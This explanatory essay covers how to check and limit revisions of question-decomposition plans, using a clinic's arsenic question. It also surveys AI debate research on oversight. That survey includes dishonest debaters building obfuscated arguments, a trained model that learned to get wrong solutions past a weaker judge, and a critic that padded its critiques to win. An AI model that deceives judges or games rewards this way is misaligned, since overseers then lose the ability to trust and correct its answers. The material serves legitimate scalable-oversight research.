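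Thirteen people from one research lab also used AMBIPOM to repair faulty plans. They used the full program in one session and, in the other, a simpler version that allowed only rewrites of the whole plan or single edits by hand. Rewriting parts of a plan took fewer rounds of conversation, but participants produced slightly better plans with the simpler version. They felt that rewriting everything was risky, and one compared it to rolling dice. They also checked results less carefully as they got tired. He et al. suggest that such programs preview the links a revision would change and warn about steps that no longer connect to anything.

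The participants could carry out steps while still revising a plan, and three of them ran their plans early to see what would fail. But He and colleagues measured the revised plans, the final answers and the effort involved, not whether earlier results still held after a revision, so the study doesn't show which finished answers are safe to keep. It is more relevant to the patch the clinic decided against, because a question about a separate arsenic unit would have supplied a missing step, one of the two kinds of repair for which partial rewriting did worst. Anyone adding a question to a plan as short as the clinic's should see the whole plan first. In a tree of thousands of questions, they could at least see the parent question, its other sub-questions and the answers that the new one will have to fit.

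## Checking the new plan and limiting further changes

The clinic's new plan has only four sub-questions, so one worker can read all of it before anyone starts. She should do so, because the people who wrote it knew about the arsenic but otherwise had to guess, just like those who wrote the first plan.

### Four checks on the new split

The draft has four questions: "How much arsenic is in the water?", "Which equipment would remove that much?", "What would it cost over five years?" and "Who could install and repair it?"

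A worker can check whether the answers would settle the main question by inventing plausible answers and trying to write a recommendation from them. Suppose two kinds of equipment remove the arsenic, one is cheaper, and a firm in town can maintain both. She starts to recommend the cheaper one, then realizes she doesn't know whether it can treat as much water as the clinic uses in a day. No sub-question covers this. The clinic can supply that figure in one line, so it belongs in the notes and doesn't need its own branch.

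Researchers use a similar check in debate, where two people or AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can imply something false using only true claims. They therefore added to every round a question about which answer the claims support.

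Each sub-question also has to make sense to a worker who sees nothing else, and three of the four drafts fail this check. A worker can't look up the price of "it" or find equipment that removes "that much". Someone who has just read the whole plan will probably miss the problem, because they know what "it" means. Someone who hasn't seen the plan should read each sub-question alone and say what they would look up.

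The new split should not repeat the fault that made the old one fail, but whether it passes this check depends on how the workers describe the fault. The new split passes if they write "Nobody asked about arsenic" but fails if they write "Nobody asked what the water contains", because the water could contain something else that the new equipment doesn't remove. The broader description is better, since arsenic is just the substance that happened to turn up.

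The last check is whether the main question is still the one the clinic approved, "How can the clinic remove arsenic from its water?" Asking what else the water contains helps answer it, because other substances can interfere with some ways of removing arsenic. Changing the main question to "How can the clinic make its water safe?" would need a new approval. Barnes and Christiano let their debaters consult a "question-definer", who explained the original question's meaning without seeing the debate. Someone at the clinic could explain the approved question in the same way, without knowing which interpretation suited the workers' plan.

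In the split after the checks, #1 and #3 refer to the answers about the water and the methods, and #2 refers to the clinic's note on how much water it uses.

| Draft | After the checks |
|---|---|
| How much arsenic is in the water? | What does the clinic's water contain, and how much of it is arsenic? |
| Which equipment would remove that much? | Which methods would remove the arsenic reported in #1 from the daily amount of water in #2? |
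| What would it cost over five years? | What would each method in #3 cost to buy and run for five years? |
| Who could install and repair it? | Who near the clinic could install and maintain each method in #3? |

One worker can do three of the checks in a single call, and a second worker can test the sub-question that looks least clear. The 25-call plan has 23 calls left after the split, so using two calls for checks is worthwhile if they have more than about a 9% chance of saving those 23.

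Even a carefully worded question can leave doubts about its meaning. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of the debater at each statement, so that an opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't change its explanation to suit what came next. If an AI model writes the clinic's sub-questions, the program could save a copy of the model at that point for the workers to consult.

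### Why revision can run on

A plan that passes every check can still prove wrong. The workers will then want to change it again, and they may not know when to stop.

One reason a plan keeps changing is that isolated workers repeat what others have done. Suppose one worker chooses the cheapest arsenic-removal unit, another replaces it because nobody nearby can repair it, and a third, who sees only the prices, changes it back. Each change is sensible on its own, but the plan ends up where it started. A list of abandoned plans in the top workspace, each with the finding that ended it, would prevent most of this repetition.

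Ought's program Patchwork could get stuck in a loop without any further human decisions. If a worker once responded to a question by asking the identical question, the program would keep repeating that action from its cache. Ought added a check to catch such loops.

Plans also tend to grow, because a finding usually adds a question and rarely removes one. If each answer leads to *m* new questions on average, a plan that starts with four questions ends up with an average of 4/(1 − *m*), which is 8 when *m* is 0.5 and 40 when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the average has no limit. Turkomatic's road trip, with its 55 subtasks, probably grew this way.

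Every plan runs into unexpected findings. A new plan often looks better than the current one partly because nobody has tested it yet.

### Budgets, caps and standards of proof

If every sub-question gets a smaller budget of calls than its parent, the work is guaranteed to end, because a question that keeps reappearing among its own sub-questions eventually gets no calls. Ought notes that strictly decreasing budgets would make Patchwork's check for loops unnecessary. The guarantee fails if someone can add calls to a branch from outside, so extra calls for one branch have to come out of the parent's budget. The work may still end without an answer, because the workers can use all their calls on new plans.

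A cap on the number of changes is the easiest limit to follow. The web agents in the study by Aghzal and colleagues, for example, could re-plan only once. But under a cap, small changes count as much as large ones, and workers with one change left may keep a bad plan to save that change for a worse problem.

The clinic could also require stronger evidence for each further change, say one flag for the first re-split and two independent flags for the next. The invented check from earlier flags 70% of wrong splits and 10% of right ones. Requiring two flags would cut false alarms to 1% of right splits but catch only 49% of wrong ones, so the workers would carry on with about half of the bad plans.

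In Barnes and Christiano's debates, a dishonest debater could return to the same question again and again, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could understand. To prevent this, they made debaters give up a little of their score to choose where the debate went next, and ended the debate when neither was willing to. The clinic could likewise deduct calls from a worker's own branch when she proposes a new split. It should not deduct calls for reporting a fault, because a worker with few left might then withhold an arsenic report.

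### A two-thirds rule

One simple rule is that a re-split may use at most two-thirds of the remaining calls, which keeps some in reserve after every change. The table shows what happens if each new plan uses its whole allowance, starting from the 41 calls that remained when the arsenic report turned up. Fractions are rounded down.

| Change | Calls left before it | Allowance | Calls left after it |
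|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41 | 27 | 14 |
| Second | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | – |

Writing a split takes two calls, so the fourth allowance is too small and the clinic can make at most three changes. Its 25-call plan fits into the first allowance, but the clinic has to count the remaining calls from the moment the fault comes to light. If it counted after using the five calls set aside for questions about the plan, 36 calls would remain and the allowance would be 24, one too few. Those five calls come out of the 14 in reserve, which makes the later allowances smaller than the table shows.

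Limiting each change to half of the remaining calls would keep more in reserve but allow only 20 calls for the first re-split, which is too few. Tripling the remaining budget from 41 calls to 123 would let the clinic make only one more change, because the first would leave it with 41.

The rule still lets workers drop every plan as soon as they have written it. They would use only two calls each time, and could write 20 splits before the allowance became too small. The clinic should therefore also cap changes at three. It shouldn't deduct the whole allowance in advance, because a plan that fails early ought to leave more for the next one. For instance, if the new water test overturned the plan after eight calls, 33 would remain and the next plan could use 22.

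If the third plan is also wrong, the workers can't split the question again, because they have used 39 calls on three plans and have only two calls left. Plans for the same question often fail for the same reason, which makes three failures more likely. If each plan had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three would fail 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If one failure raised the chance of the next to 50%, all three would fail 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

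A hard limit would then leave the clinic without a recommendation, even if a fourth plan would have worked. With the same prospects as the first re-split, that plan would have been worth a net 55 calls. A plan would rarely have such good prospects after three failures, but the clinic may still want to try it because it needs safe water. The workers should not be able to lift the limit themselves. They can use one of their last two calls to tell the clinic what they found and why each plan failed, and let the clinic decide whether to continue.

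### When nobody can find the flaw

These limits assume that somebody can tell when a plan has failed, and preferably where. That is very hard with what Barnes and Christiano call an *obfuscated argument*. Its conclusion is false because a few of its many steps are wrong, but nobody, including the person who made it, knows which ones.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a very large number that a quick test proves to be a product of smaller numbers, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. They don't think this trick would work in a debate, because it looks so different from an honest argument.

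They also give a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater supports a false claim with two others, exactly one of which is false, chosen so that each is equally likely to be the false one. She then supports each of those in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps at the bottom and only one is false, so each step is 99.9% likely to be true even though the conclusion is false.

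Suppose a judge thinks that an argument of this size is equally likely to be sound or to contain one such flaw. She checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. With a sound argument, this always happens. With the flawed one, it happens 924 times out of 1,024, or about 90% of the time. The chance of a flaw therefore falls only from 50% to

0.90 / (1 + 0.90) = 47%

To bring it down to 5%, she would have to check about 970 of the 1,024 steps. The top-down search for faults would need at most 21 checks in a tree of this shape, but it depends on workers being able to tell which branch looks doubtful, and here both branches look equally sound at every level.

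As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The honest arguments were long too. Some had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about one small claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes later said they hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so the flaws may be easier to find than they seemed.

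This can happen in a tree of questions even when nobody is dishonest. According to Barnes, the equivalent is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. If such a tree gives a wrong answer, people can't always tell it from a good tree without working through all of it.

Spot checks still work when a conclusion can survive a few errors. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding a wrong step in an argument that fails (1 − 0.9³⁰). The clinic can check all four of its sub-questions. But in a plan with a thousand steps, a water engineer might be rightly sure that something is wrong without being able to name the step. A rule that accepts only evidence against a particular step would exclude her objection.

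### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which someone like the engineer can win without finding the flaw. It has two AI players, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates how likely her claim is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each of those is.
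3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the last two steps with that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice gains points when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. The bigger the error, the more points she gains or loses.

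Suppose exactly one of four sub-claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob rates each at 75%, and also says that the four can't all be true. If Alice picks one and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.25 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

She also gains nothing on average by calling it too high. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to pick the false sub-claim himself. With four sub-claims per round and five rounds, he would find the flaw by guessing in only one of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average.

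An honest Alice can win if she knows the correct answer to every sub-claim and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number. If all four sub-claims are true, *ρ* is 2 when the conclusion needs only three of them and 4 when it needs all four.

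The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ* raised to the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, five rounds take about 32 debates for *ρ* = 2 and 1,024 for *ρ* = 4. So an argument that needs every step to be right gains little over picking steps at random.

Bob needs to be about as capable as Alice and to adapt to the way she argues. The proof shows that he can compete with her if he uses more computation than she does, but the bound on the extra work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice should split each claim into only a few parts. The guarantee applies to average scores, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

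If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and three new co-authors corrected the error in a July 2026 revision.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer summary of the original version, states that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. In reply, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. Her concern had always been how to recognize a good argument that looks like an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. She also pointed out that the original condition excluded any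 argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

The clinic's recommendation is partly an argument of that kind, because it holds only if the water test is right, the equipment removes the arsenic and someone maintains the equipment. All three conditions are necessary, but the clinic can support each with more than one piece of evidence. A second water test from another laboratory, for example, would make the plan less dependent on a single result.

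### Attempts to test it

Most recent experiments on debate leave out the recursive splitting. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematical problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic that argued against each solution, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. They had to limit the length of the critiques because, in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time. A checker whose reward depends on getting plans rejected could cause the same problem for the clinic and also prolong the revisions.

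The research group Arcadia Alignment selected the best of many sampled arguments instead of training the debaters, and found that adding a critic generally improved accuracy. The group lists recursive splitting as future work.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate itself in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions about long texts, and a stronger model judged the final sub-claims. The models didn't learn reliably. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average score was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's guesses were all close to 50%, and the last sub-claim had no direct connection to the one above it.

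Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory. They used shallow trees and no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the method copes with obfuscation. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and not just to the size of the models. They may be right, but experiments on models this small can't show whether they are, especially if the models struggle to write sensible sub-claims. Guan and Hou suggest measuring how well each sub-claim fits the claim above it, and discarding those that don't fit, before any training.
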